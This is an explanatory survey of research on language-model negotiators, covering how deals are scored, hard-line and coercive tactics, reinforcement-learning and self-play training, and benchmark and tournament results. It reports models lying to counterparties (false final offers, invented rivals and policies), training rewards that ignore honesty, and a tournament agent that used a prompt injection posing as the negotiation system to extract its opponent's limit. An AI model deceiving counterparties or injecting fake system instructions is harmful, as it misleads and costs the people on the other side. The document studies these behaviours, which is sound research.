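# Coercive and hard-line tactics in language-model negotiators trained by self-play and feedback

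## What counts as a hard-line tactic, and how is a negotiation scored?

A language-model negotiator is a program that uses a large language model, such as GPT or Claude, to bargain in writing for a person or company. AI agents already buy goods, make bookings and arrange meetings for their users, and some of those tasks involve dealing with someone who wants the opposite outcome. Researchers mostly study these negotiators in simulations where two models haggle over a price or divide a set of goods. They have seen models open with extreme offers, falsely claim that an offer is final and invent competing bids. They have also asked whether such tactics come from the original model, its instructions or further training.

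*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses a typical set-up in which two models trade everyday goods, such as a kilogram of rice. Each model receives a role, a product description, a short persona and a private price limit. In every round, both send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. If six rounds pass without a trade, both get nothing. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the two sides take turns. Its models also write private reasoning, which the software removes before the opponent's turn, so researchers can compare that reasoning with what the model told the opponent.

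### Scoring a deal

A party's private limit is its reservation price, the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. When the buyer's limit is above the seller's, a deal can benefit both, and the difference between the two limits is the surplus. In an example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a seller could get $1 for a bag of rice on the open market, and a buyer could get the same rice there for $2. The surplus is $1, and any price between $1 and $2 leaves both better off. An even split, at $1.50, is the Nash bargaining solution, the price that maximizes the product of the two gains.

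A side's surplus share is the fraction of the surplus that it gets in a closed deal:

- buyer's share = (buyer's reservation price − price) ÷ surplus
- seller's share = (price − seller's reservation price) ÷ surplus

The two shares always add up to 1. A price beyond one side's limit gives that side a negative share, which means it would have done better to refuse.

The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, counting only those where a mutually beneficial deal exists. Joint surplus is the sum of both sides' gains, with a failed negotiation counted as zero. When price is the only issue, changing it just moves money from one side to the other, so average joint surplus depends only on how many deals close. When the two sides negotiate over several goods that they value differently, the division also affects the total.

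A negotiator's average result is its deal rate multiplied by its average surplus share in closed deals. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show why it helps to report the two factors separately. They ran 13 models against the same simulated counterparts. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 closed nearly the same share of the possible deals (99.9% and 99.3%), but Doubao took 52% of the surplus in its closed deals and Claude took 70%. The test also included cases where the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, and the scoring counted any agreement in those cases as an error.

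Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and it costs the seller $60, so the surplus is $40. If the buyer proposes an even split at $80 and the deal always closes, each side gains $20. Now suppose the buyer takes a hard line and insists on $68. Each closed deal gives the buyer $32 and the seller $8. Some sellers will refuse, because they cannot see the buyer's limit and may hold out for more. The buyer still does better on average than with the even split if more than 62.5% of deals close, since 0.625 × $32 = $20. If 75% close, the buyer expects $24, a gain of $4, and the seller expects $6, a loss of $14. Expected joint surplus falls from $40 to $30 because a quarter of the deals fail.

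### From firmness to coercion

The same buyer could push for a low price in many ways. The table runs roughly from the ordinary to the coercive.

| Tactic | What the buyer might write | False statement? | Seller left worse off than with no deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme anchor | "I can offer you $20." | No | No |
| Slow concession | "$62, then. All right, $63." | No | No |
| True final offer | "$68 is my last offer," and the buyer leaves if the seller refuses | No | No |
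| False final offer | "$68 is all I can spend," with $100 available | Yes | No |
| Invented rival or market price | "Another shop has it for $65," when no such shop exists | Yes | No |
| Emotional pressure | "You'd be letting my family down. Decide now." | Sometimes | No |
| Threat | "Take $68 or I'll post bad reviews of your shop." | Not necessarily | Yes |

The order is only approximate. A sincere plea is milder than a made-up rival.

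An anchor is an opening offer meant to pull the final price towards it, and it need not contain any claim. Slow concession need not contain one either, and it does not reliably win more of the surplus. Zhang and colleagues included simple programs that gave up a fixed part of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. The program that gave up 1% at a time closed 92% of possible deals and won 27% of the surplus overall, while the one that gave up 30% closed nearly all of them and won 39%. This result may not carry over to every opponent, because their simulated counterpart responds partly to how the other side has been conceding.

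An ultimatum is an offer that a negotiator presents as final, saying that refusal will end the negotiation. It can be honest. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1980) imagines a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that his limit is $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the limit has become real. An agent authorized to spend no more than $16,000 is in the same position, as is a model with a hard budget. Schelling warns that both sides may commit to incompatible positions and end up with no deal.

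Much of the commitment language in these experiments ("final offer", "non-negotiable") is not backed by anything like that bet. A buyer trained by Liu and colleagues had a budget of $56 but offered $30 and wrote "I can go no higher." This is a bluff, a false statement made to win a concession. Some cases are less clear. Schelling separates lying about facts from tactical firmness. A buyer who could pay 20 may be truly resolved not to go above 16, and whether "I won't pay more" is false depends on what he would do after a refusal. Researchers can't look up a language model's resolve, but they can check its message against the limit in its instructions, and "I can go no higher" fails that check whatever the model would have done next.

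How well an ultimatum works also depends on who needs the deal. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies a board game in which models negotiate contracts that pay points for each other's success. When the players' positions were unequal, take-it-or-leave-it offers were associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points for one of the two players. Deadline pressure was associated with a gain of 1.3 points when both players depended on each other, and usually with a loss when their positions were unequal. These are correlations, so the tactics may not have caused the gains or losses.

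Bluffs about the outside world go further than ordinary haggling. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models, most of all OpenAI's o4-mini, made up claims about their alternatives to a deal. A negotiator that simply never reveals its limit is not bluffing. Miceli-Barone and colleagues score honesty from 0 to 4, giving 0 to an outright lie, 1 to a misleading but technically true statement, and 2 to withholding information without lying.

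Emotional pressure may or may not involve a lie. *EvoEmo* (2025), which studies a method for optimising a negotiating model's emotional style, found sellers creating false urgency. One warned that the price would rise unless the buyer committed within five rounds. The paper calls this threatening, but the buyer could still leave and be no worse off than before, so it counts as pressure rather than a threat.

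A threat, in the strict sense, is a statement that unless the other side gives way, the speaker will make it worse off than if the talks simply failed. In *Coercion*, an encyclopedia article on the philosophy of the subject, Kiener explains that judging whether someone is made worse off requires a baseline. In a one-off sale, the natural baseline is no sale. A buyer who walks away leaves the seller where she was before the talks began, and her reservation price already reflects what else she could do with the item. If the buyer also posted bad reviews, she would be worse off than that baseline.

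The baseline is harder to establish when the parties have a continuing relationship. If a customer has bought from the same shop every week for years, leaving makes the shop worse off than it expected to be. Kiener describes the philosopher Robert Nozick's distinction between what people normally expect to happen and what morality requires, and philosophers still disagree about which comparison matters. Schelling counts calling a costly strike over a few cents of wages as a threat, although a strike is also a refusal to deal. He calls something a threat only if the speaker would have no incentive to carry it out once the demand had failed. That excludes a lawsuit the speaker would gladly file anyway, but the strict sense above includes it.

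Everyday usage is even looser. *Questioning threats*, an advice page from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, lists walking away as a threat, alongside filing a lawsuit and damaging a reputation. Some researchers do distinguish firmness from threats. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had models bargain over road space and labelled "push" and "threat" separately. When labelling the models' private notes, they did not count firmness alone as pressure on the opponent. Counts of "threats" from different studies are comparable only if the studies made this distinction in the same way.

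### Two views of toughness

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, see softness as failing the user. They found that leading models routinely gave up contested positions after limited resistance, and they warn that a friendly assistant may disclose its user's private information unprompted. In their view, training for helpful, agreeable conversation produces a poor delegate. In a transcript from Liu and colleagues, for example, an untrained buyer with $56 to spend opened at $50, received a counteroffer of $60, and went straight to $56. It had treated its limit as a target, and its user gained nothing. After Hua and colleagues trained a small model to bargain, 78% of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, up from 3%.

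Miceli-Barone and colleagues consider the harm to the other party, who loses money by relying on what a deceitful agent wrote. They found that training models for profit made them stronger bargainers and less honest. They argue that developers need to adjust the reward, impose outside honesty constraints or train explicitly against deception before deploying such agents.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a low opening, patience and a true final offer all protect the user without a false statement. The buyer that opened at $50 had plenty of room to improve honestly. The positions do conflict when a lie would lower the price further. Even honest toughness can reduce the two sides' combined gain, though. In the $68 example, the buyer gets $4 more and the seller gets $14 less. Someone who buys and sells equally often, taking this hard line as a buyer and facing it as a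 seller, would average $15 per negotiation instead of $20.

### How a model learns to bargain differently

The simplest way to change how a model negotiates is to change its instructions. A developer can tell it to maximise its own gain, be fair or play a character without changing its trained parameters (its weights). Liu and colleagues created three difficult sellers this way. One begged, one used insults and threats, and one refused nearly every offer. The effect lasts only as long as the instructions stay in the prompt.

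An AI critic also influences a player through its prompt. The critic is a model that reads a finished negotiation and advises a player how to do better next time. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) had two models haggle over a balloon, with the seller opening at $20 and the buyer at $10. After each game, the critic gave one player three suggestions. That player began the next game with the earlier dialogue and the advice in its prompt, while its opponent started afresh. The advice can introduce a hard-line tactic. For example, one critic suggested that a seller tell the buyer about other interested buyers, though the game had none.

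Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The model plays many negotiations, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind of text that earned high rewards. The reward is usually the trained side's surplus share, with zero for no deal. Liu and colleagues also gave −1 to a buyer that offered more than its budget. Several of the studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the mathematical reasoning paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second model to predict how much reward to expect (this model is also called a critic, though it gives no advice). GRPO drops that model and compares attempts with each other. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model produces several responses to the same prompt, the algorithm measures each reward against the group's average and spread, and the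 update moves the model towards the better responses and away from the worse ones.

If the buyer in the $100 and $60 example makes four attempts, of which two close at $80, one closes at $68 and one fails, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0, with an average of 0.45. The update strongly favours the text that led to $68, slightly favours the two even splits, and discourages the failure. The reward does not depend on how the buyer got the price, so an honest last offer and an invented rival that both end at $68 earn the same 0.8, and the seller's loss does not count. When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, there is nothing to compare, and the model learns essentially nothing from that group, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains. A buyer so extreme that all its attempts end in deadlock therefore does not learn which was closest to a deal.

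In fixed-opponent training only one side's model changes, so it can adapt to an opponent whose habits stay the same. In self-play, copies of one model negotiate with each other. In self-play training the model also learns from these games, so each gain in toughness makes its opponent tougher too. Miceli-Barone and colleagues, for example, train a single set of added weights that plays both buyer and seller. Fu and colleagues use the term "self-play" more loosely, since only one of their players improves. They were inspired by AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Unlike Go players, two bargainers can both lose, by refusing offers that would have left each of them better off.

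## How hard do models bargain without special instructions?

Tests that give a model only a role, a price limit and a goal provide a baseline for judging what instructions, coaching or training add. In such tests from 2025 and 2026, models often asked for a lot and then conceded easily. Stronger models kept more of the surplus. In the largest test that counted false statements, many models also bluffed without being told to.

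### Hard openings, soft resistance

*LLM Rationalis?* compared models with people in the same house sale. Both sides saw an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000, so the surplus was $10,000. Each of four OpenAI models played 100 games against itself, and the human results came from an earlier experiment. People typically settled at $230,000, an even split. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with none of the surplus. The seller got about 13% of the surplus with o4-mini and 35% with GPT-4.1-nano.

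The paper reports that models playing the buyer anchored at $225,000, the seller's limit, while people anchored near the middle. The figure comes from a curve fitted to each side's offers, and its meaning is unclear because the paper describes it both as the opening offer and as the centre of the curve. The buyer prompts in the appendix also name $225,000 as the target price, so buyers that offered that amount may have been following their prompts.

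The sellers' behaviour is harder to explain away. When selling, three of the four models often revealed the lowest price they would accept early on, against their instructions. In the same game, a model could look tough as a buyer, by asking for the whole surplus, and weak as a seller, by giving it away.

The paper also scores how each side conceded. Its rigidity index is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of turns and a is how fast the fitted curve moves. The index is close to 1 for a negotiator who holds still and then concedes in a short burst, and close to 0 for one who spreads concessions evenly. Human buyers scored 0.64 and GPT-4.1-mini buyers scored 0.008. The paper interprets the low score as over-compliance, but those buyers typically asked for $225,000 and got it. A buyer that hardly moves can also score near 0 because its fitted curve is nearly flat, so the prices are a better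 guide than the index.

In another experiment, the prompts gave one or both sides a stronger position, with good alternatives and no hurry. The models mostly failed to use it. Given full details of the house, o4-mini typically settled at $235,000 when the buyer was strong and $226,300 when the seller was strong, the opposite of what one would expect.

All four are small OpenAI models released by May 2025. The paper concludes that bargaining does not improve with better models, but these four are too narrow a sample to establish this, and the broader tests below contradict it.

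In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) examined how well the first price predicts the final price. They tested six models in games from an earlier platform, NegotiationArena. Each model played 120 games as buyer and 120 as seller. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to come out ahead in both roles, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller and badly as a buyer.

In a separate experiment, Gemini and Claude each haggled 100 times with a copy of itself. The seller's cost ranged from 20 to 40 units and the buyer's limit from 60 to 80, and the seller spoke first. Ríos and colleagues expressed the opening and final prices as fractions of the surplus, the gap between the cost and the limit. The rank correlation between the two fractions was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The shared scale inflates these correlations. Even if every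 seller opened at 50 and every game closed at 45, the two fractions would be correlated because both depend on the same cost and limit. Still, most final prices were close to the opening price, so the buyers gained little by haggling.

Those openings clustered at round numbers, especially 50, regardless of what the item had cost the seller. They were not extreme. Every buyer could pay at least 60, so a seller that opened at 50 gave up at least 10 units with its first offer.

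In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the purchase of a car, with ten terms to settle, including price, delivery and warranty. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition. In 123 deals for a sedan, the first price proposed was a far better predictor of the final price than how much either side cared about price. The researchers did not assign opening prices at random, so these results do not prove that the opening price caused the final one.

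The car sellers often gave way on features other than price, which a test of price alone would not detect. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors or warranties, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers that gave up their preferred car type or interior got almost no increase in price in return. Buyers averaged 0.65 and sellers 0.45 on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is a side's ideal contract.

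Cosentino and colleagues then gave the seller a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, but the seller showed no sign of gaining from this advantage. Its average fell to 0.40, a drop small enough to be chance, while the buyer's rose to 0.72 and failed negotiations went from 13% to 22%. The model's written reasoning showed that it had understood the list but mostly used it to work out what to concede.

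A model can therefore open with an extreme offer and still give in easily, because its opening offer is separate from how it responds to later pressure. In the earlier example, the buyer values an item at $100 and it costs the seller $60. If the buyer opens at $20 but jumps to $90 at the first refusal, it keeps 25% of the surplus. If it opens at $70 and goes no higher than $78, it keeps 55%. Zhang and colleagues saw both patterns among their 13 models and named them "anchor-and-concede" and "anchor-and-hold". Other models started near the middle, accepted quickly or refused too much. Each model kept its style against all six kinds of counterpart in the test.

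### Stronger models keep more

The test by Zhang and colleagues gives the cleanest comparison of models because each faced the same 1,800 negotiations. The prompt set a firm limit and left the style of bargaining to the model. GPT-4o-mini, included as a weaker reference, closed 52% of the possible deals and took 36% of the surplus in those it closed. GPT-5.5 closed 99% and took 61%, and GLM-5.1 closed 95% and took 72%. The rules stopped both sides from withdrawing a concession, so the shares might differ in a free conversation.

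All 13 models, including the strong ones, took a smaller share of the surplus when the counterpart's messages gave real clues to its attitude than when those clues were muted. The wording never changed the offer itself, because the simulated counterpart fixed its price before a separate model wrote the message. The loss ranged from about 1 percentage point for GPT-5.4 to about 6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. The models made needlessly large concessions in response to warm messages, and pressure disrupted their strategy. Most models did worst against the counterpart that played hardball.

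*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tests bargaining as one part of running a business for a year. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of its suppliers' bargaining range, and Kimi K2.6, the lowest of 18 models, kept 60%. A buyer that accepted every opening quote would have kept 50%, so these figures look better than they are. No model got prices down to the supplier's minimum. In supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) likewise found that more capable models realised more of the available surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. The newest models named here, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had been released by May 2026, and later ones may bargain harder.

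Some models already do well against trained people. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, built a benchmark from the cases used in a business-school negotiation course and had GPT-5 negotiate against some of the students. When GPT-5 was buying a property and price was the only issue, it took 58% of the surplus across 34 closed deals without added planning tools. In a job negotiation with seven issues, students who had just been coached on that kind of case averaged 54% against GPT-5 with planning tools, a lead that could be due to chance.

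### How often do they bluff?

Most of these studies do not show how hard models bargain without special instructions. Ríos and colleagues measure only prices and payoffs. Cosentino and colleagues also measure concessions and what each side believed about the other, and Zhang and colleagues also measure beliefs and rule-breaking. The main measures in these three studies do not count the models' own bluffs, ultimatums or pressure.

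Zhu and colleagues counted lies in more than 25,000 negotiations between models. A judge model compared each side's claims with that side's private instructions. It counted invented facts, false statements about the speaker's own limits and false claims about the rules, but not vague remarks such as "budget is tight". In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played a recruiter and claimed that company policy reserved longer holidays for vice-presidents, though its instructions contained no such policy. In another, Grok 3 called $15 million "our absolute cap" when it had no cap, which this report counts as a false final offer.

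The table gives lies per message for eight of the 13 models, without added planning tools. A message can contain more than one lie.

| Model | Lies per message, price only | Lies per message, several issues | Surplus share, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.24 | 0.48 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 50% |
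| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 50% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.12 | 0.03 | 45% |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 0.47 | 0.06 | 41% |

Most models lied more when price was the only issue, though Gemini 3 Pro lied less. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiators who can discuss only price have few arguments besides claims the other side cannot check, such as those about costs or rival quotes.

Lying was associated with slightly better results. In 3,270 deals over several issues, telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with getting 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. At that rate, the expected difference between a model that lies once in ten messages and one that lies four times in ten is about 1 point. The association is statistically clear but small, although Zhu and colleagues call it strong. The lies may not have caused the better results. The analysis leaves out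 the price-only games, where most models lied more.

A second judge rated each negotiator's reputation and gave lower marks for false urgency, threats and ultimatums. If threats or ultimatums dominated a negotiation, the collaboration score was capped at 35 out of 100. The published reputation score averages five qualities, so it does not show how often models made threats or ultimatums. Negotiators with a 10-point lead in reputation tended to take 2.3 percentage points less of the surplus.

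*LLM Rationalis?* reports rarer deception, but it covers only one kind of bluff, inventing an alternative to the deal. o4-mini did this 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people. These small differences are weak evidence that models bluff more than people do, because GPT-4.1 labelled the bluffs and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators.

### Individual success and the joint result

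A negotiator can do well for its user without doing badly by the other side. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had models divide sets of items that the two sides valued differently. They then treated the choice of negotiator as a "meta-game" and used the results of the pairings to estimate its equilibria, in which no user could gain by switching negotiators. They measured regret (how much a user would gain by switching), total welfare, and whether either side would rather have had the other's items.

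Among nine language-model variants, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness and were also the hardest to exploit. A simple, rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, whose softness put them at a disadvantage. These models are old, so the ranking of companies probably no longer holds.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a larger study, covers more than 5,000 games and 30 models. More capable models wasted less of the joint surplus but also took more from weaker opponents. A user who switches to a stronger model may therefore increase the combined gains while leaving the other side worse off.

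In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents traded coloured chips. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals and earned the most, even though many of their proposals were rejected. The language models traded more conservatively and earned about as much in total as the people.

### Does training for agreeableness make models soft?

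This conjecture is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. Hua and colleagues blame training for helpful, agreeable conversation. *LLM Rationalis?* makes a similar guess about o4-mini, which led with friendly rapport even where assertiveness might have served it better. A direct test would compare how one model bargains with the same opponents before and after its assistant training.

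In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) asked 120 pairs of models to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games. Each pair consisted of the same model before and after assistant training. The earlier version predicted better in 75 of 79 usable comparisons for repeated bargaining over a sum of money, and in 25 of 26 for haggling over a price. The later version did better on one-shot games and on the first round of longer ones. Shapira and colleagues infer that training pulls a model towards behaviour that people approve of, and away from the bluffing and retaliation that develop over several rounds.

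That fits the agreeableness explanation, but predicting whether a person will accept an offer is different from bargaining. Assistant training also changes many things at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of agreeableness. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) draws on 15 studies and finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to game-theoretic equilibrium than people. These are different traits, and a player following an equilibrium strategy can be very hard on an opponent.

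Some findings fit the explanation badly. In the car negotiations, the same Qwen model gave buyers what it inferred they wanted when it was selling, but withheld what it inferred sellers wanted when it was buying. A general tendency to please should have softened its bargaining in both roles. Selling may resemble the customer service that assistants learn to provide, but this is another guess. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are also trained assistants, yet both can take well over half of the surplus.

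Much of this softness could come from a lack of skill. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini its counterpart's actual limit, urgency and attitude, the model still captured little of the surplus it had been missing. To help both sides, Cosentino and colleagues made them name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Among pairs that knew each other's priorities, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient.

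## Do aggressive or manipulative instructions win better deals?

A developer who finds a model too soft can prompt it to act ruthless, charming or pitiful. Experiments with such prompts can show whether a manner works, but not whether a model would choose it unprompted. The results depend heavily on the opponent. Aggression often worked against one compliant model but did badly in a tournament where many different agents could walk away.

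### Begging and insults

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, built NegotiationArena, a platform with three games that Ríos and colleagues later reused. In the first, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other starts with the reverse, and they can trade. In the second, a version of the ultimatum game, one player has $100 to divide. The players can exchange counteroffers for up to eight turns, and both get nothing if they don't agree. In the third, a seller whose item cost 40 units to make bargains with a buyer who values it at 60.

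Bianchi and colleagues tested different negotiating styles by varying only the second player's instructions. The first player was always plain GPT-4, in a version from November 2023. The second was also GPT-4, either plain or with an extra instruction. One instruction told it to be cunning and to humiliate and insult its opponent. The other told it to fake desperation and beg. Each pairing played each game 80 times.

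Faking desperation raised the player's payoff by about 20% against plain GPT-4. One buyer combined emotional pressure with a bluff, pleading that its funds were "so limited" and asking for a price of 45, although buyers in that game had 100 units to spend.

The insults had a more mixed effect. In the ultimatum game, the insulting player won 82% of the decisive games, while a plain second player almost never got more than half the money. Yet the insulting player and the plain one both averaged about $49. The win rate leaves out ties, including failed negotiations where both players get zero, so it doesn't reflect the failures that insults caused. The average payoff does. For example, if the insulting player got $65 in each deal and about 75% of the games ended in a deal, it would average $49, roughly what an even split would give it, while its opponent would average only $26.

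The insults may not have caused the wins either. The same instruction also told the model to get more than its opponent, and the model opened low. In one price game it mocked the seller's asking price and bid 10. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4's next offer tended to fall near the average of the last two offers. A low bid would pull down such a seller's next offer even if the buyer were polite. If the seller asks for 50, a bid of 40 puts the average at 45, and a bid of 10 puts it at 30. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need an insulting buyer and a polite buyer that make the same offers.

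### A tournament of prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, a competition run from MIT in which 253 people, many recruited from negotiation courses, wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only the prompts differed. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, where price was the only issue, and over a tenancy and a job offer, which had several issues to trade. The standard instructions told the agents they could walk away. The first analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in the journal PNAS in June 2026 covers more than 180,000.

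GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised warmth. Vaccaro and colleagues define warmth as being friendly, sympathetic or sociable and showing a nonjudgmental understanding of the other side. One of them rated some of the prompts by hand as a check. Each prompt also has a dominance score, which reflects roughly how hard it pushes the agent's own interests. Both scores describe the instructions, so an agent with a warm prompt could still have written cold messages.

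The analysis fits an equation to the results:

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × warmth + b₂ × dominance + error

The same sum predicts the log odds of reaching a deal. The table uses the 2025 version's coefficients to show what the equations predict when one score rises from 0 to 100 and the other stays the same.

| Outcome | Warmth from 0 to 100 | Dominance from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of negotiations closed, price only | from 55% to 73% | no clear change |
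| Share of negotiations closed, several issues | from 57% to 73% | no clear change |
| Own points, all negotiations, several issues | +259 | no clear change |
| Own points, closed deals only, several issues | −61 | +41 |
| Both sides' points, all negotiations, several issues | +547 | no clear change |
| Both sides' points, closed deals only, several issues | no clear change | −11 |

Warm agents did better and created more total value, but only because they closed more deals. When a deal closed, they got about 60 points less than cold agents, out of roughly 1,800. Dominant agents took slightly more from closed deals, but the two sides together got very slightly less.

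When price was the only issue, neither warmth nor dominance scores had a clear effect on how much value an agent claimed, whether or not the analysis included failed negotiations. For these negotiations, which most resemble the haggling in other studies, the 2025 figures show only that warm agents closed more often and left the other side more satisfied. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, summarise the published analysis more strongly, writing that warmth was consistently linked to better outcomes on all the key measures and that dominance was especially effective for claiming value.

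The effects are also small. In the 2025 version, warmth and dominance together explain less than 1% of the variation in value claimed, points earned or value created, so a cold agent could easily beat a warm one in any single negotiation.

The prompt with the most hard-line tactics, "The Art of the Deal", scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. Its author told the agent to open with extreme demands, lie about deadlines, fabricate facts, exaggerate the competition, attack the opponent personally and issue "ultimatums or threats". According to MIT Sloan (2026), the business school where several of the researchers work, other agents routinely walked away from this agent. So many of its negotiations failed that it struggled to claim value, its author's only goal. Because the prompt combines so many tactics, its failure does not show which of them drove opponents away, or what effect threats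 have on their own.

The agent "Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt described it as a therapist rather than a negotiator, with building rapport as its main goal. The prompt told it to label the other side's emotions, agree with any criticism, keep asking what the other side wanted and why, and use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It closed deals, claimed value for itself and left its opponents satisfied.

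### Does warmth win?

MIT Sloan announced that warm agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones. The tournament format supports part of this claim. All the agents faced the same field of opponents, so a warm agent could not do well just by drawing easy ones.

But the entrants chose how warm to make their prompts, so warmth was not randomly assigned, and the prompts also differed in many other ways, including length, detail and skill. Someone who thinks hard about the other side's needs may write a prompt that is both warmer and better. An extreme case is "Loser", the published example of a cold, submissive prompt, which reads "Be the worst negotiator possible" and scores 0 for both warmth and dominance. An agent like that loses because its author told it to negotiate badly, yet its results count as evidence against coldness. One joke entry would not change the overall finding,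 but there could be less obvious differences in quality across all the entries, and the equation adjusts only for dominance.

A better test would compare two versions of one prompt that differ only in whether they include the warm passages. Vaccaro and Curhan propose similar experiments, in which researchers would set an agent's warmth and dominance separately. They treat the best combination as an open question and cite mixed results from research on people. In one experiment, a warm style led to worse financial results in haggling, while in another, displays of positive emotion helped to close deals and win concessions.

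The choice of model may also have favoured warmth. Only 68% of the chair negotiations in the 2025 tables ended in a deal. GPT-4o-mini was also the weak reference model in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where it closed far fewer of the possible deals than GPT-5.5. If warmth helps mainly by preventing failed negotiations, it would help much less with a model that rarely fails. The slightly worse terms in closed deals could then outweigh the benefit. This is a guess, because none of the studies discussed here reran the tournament with a 2026 model.

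The overall ranking also rewarded warmth, because the organisers scored agents on the impression they left on the other side as well as on value claimed, value created and speed. Scoring impressions is reasonable, since an unhappy supplier may not come back, but it means an agent could rank well overall without winning the best terms.

Warmth does not imply honesty either. "Therapist 2.0" was friendly so that it could extract more. "Mr. Nice Guy", the published example of a warm but submissive prompt, instructs its agent to act as though it has no thought of its own gain. The agent is also to say that it runs a group of 21,000 people, mostly students, and could find at least ten buyers for the seller's tables by the next day, and to ask for a free table in return. The sale is simulated, so the agent has no such group and cannot deliver any buyers. The prompt still scores 95 for warmth because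 the score measures manner, not truthfulness. The results therefore support a friendly manner, including a manipulative one, over open hostility, but they do not show that honest agents did better than dishonest ones.

One deceptive agent, "Inject+Voss", was among the best at claiming value, though it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. It used a prompt injection, which is text that a model mistakes for a legitimate instruction. The agent posed as the system running the negotiation and asked its opponent to list three offers, from the opponent's opening offer to its best and final one, promising that the other negotiator would not see the answer. Once the opponent had revealed its limit, the agent answered any worse offer with "How am I supposed to do that?", a question from the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

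The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparation. It worked through its goals, the importance of each issue, its walkaway point and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating, and kept this reasoning hidden. It ranked near the top for the total value of its deals and for the other side's satisfaction. Its success is another reason to doubt that an agent's manner decided the results, since one prompt can improve both planning and manners.

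### Assigned personalities

In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) assigned the personalities themselves, which removes the problem of entrants choosing their own. Pairs of agents negotiated the price of consumer goods. The disagreeable prompt described each agent as very unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. The agreeable prompt used the opposite adjectives. A third, more neutral prompt described the agent as direct, candid, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. Each model negotiated 100 times with each prompt. The table shows how often the agents agreed.

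| Prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personality | 37% | 18% | 31% |
| Agreeable | 71% | 26% | 60% |
| Blunt, in neutral words | 16% | 7% | 10% |
| Disagreeable | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Another table in the same paper lists Claude's rate without a personality as 40%, but the pattern is the same with either figure. A fourth model, Grok-3, never reached a deal under any prompt, including the plain one.

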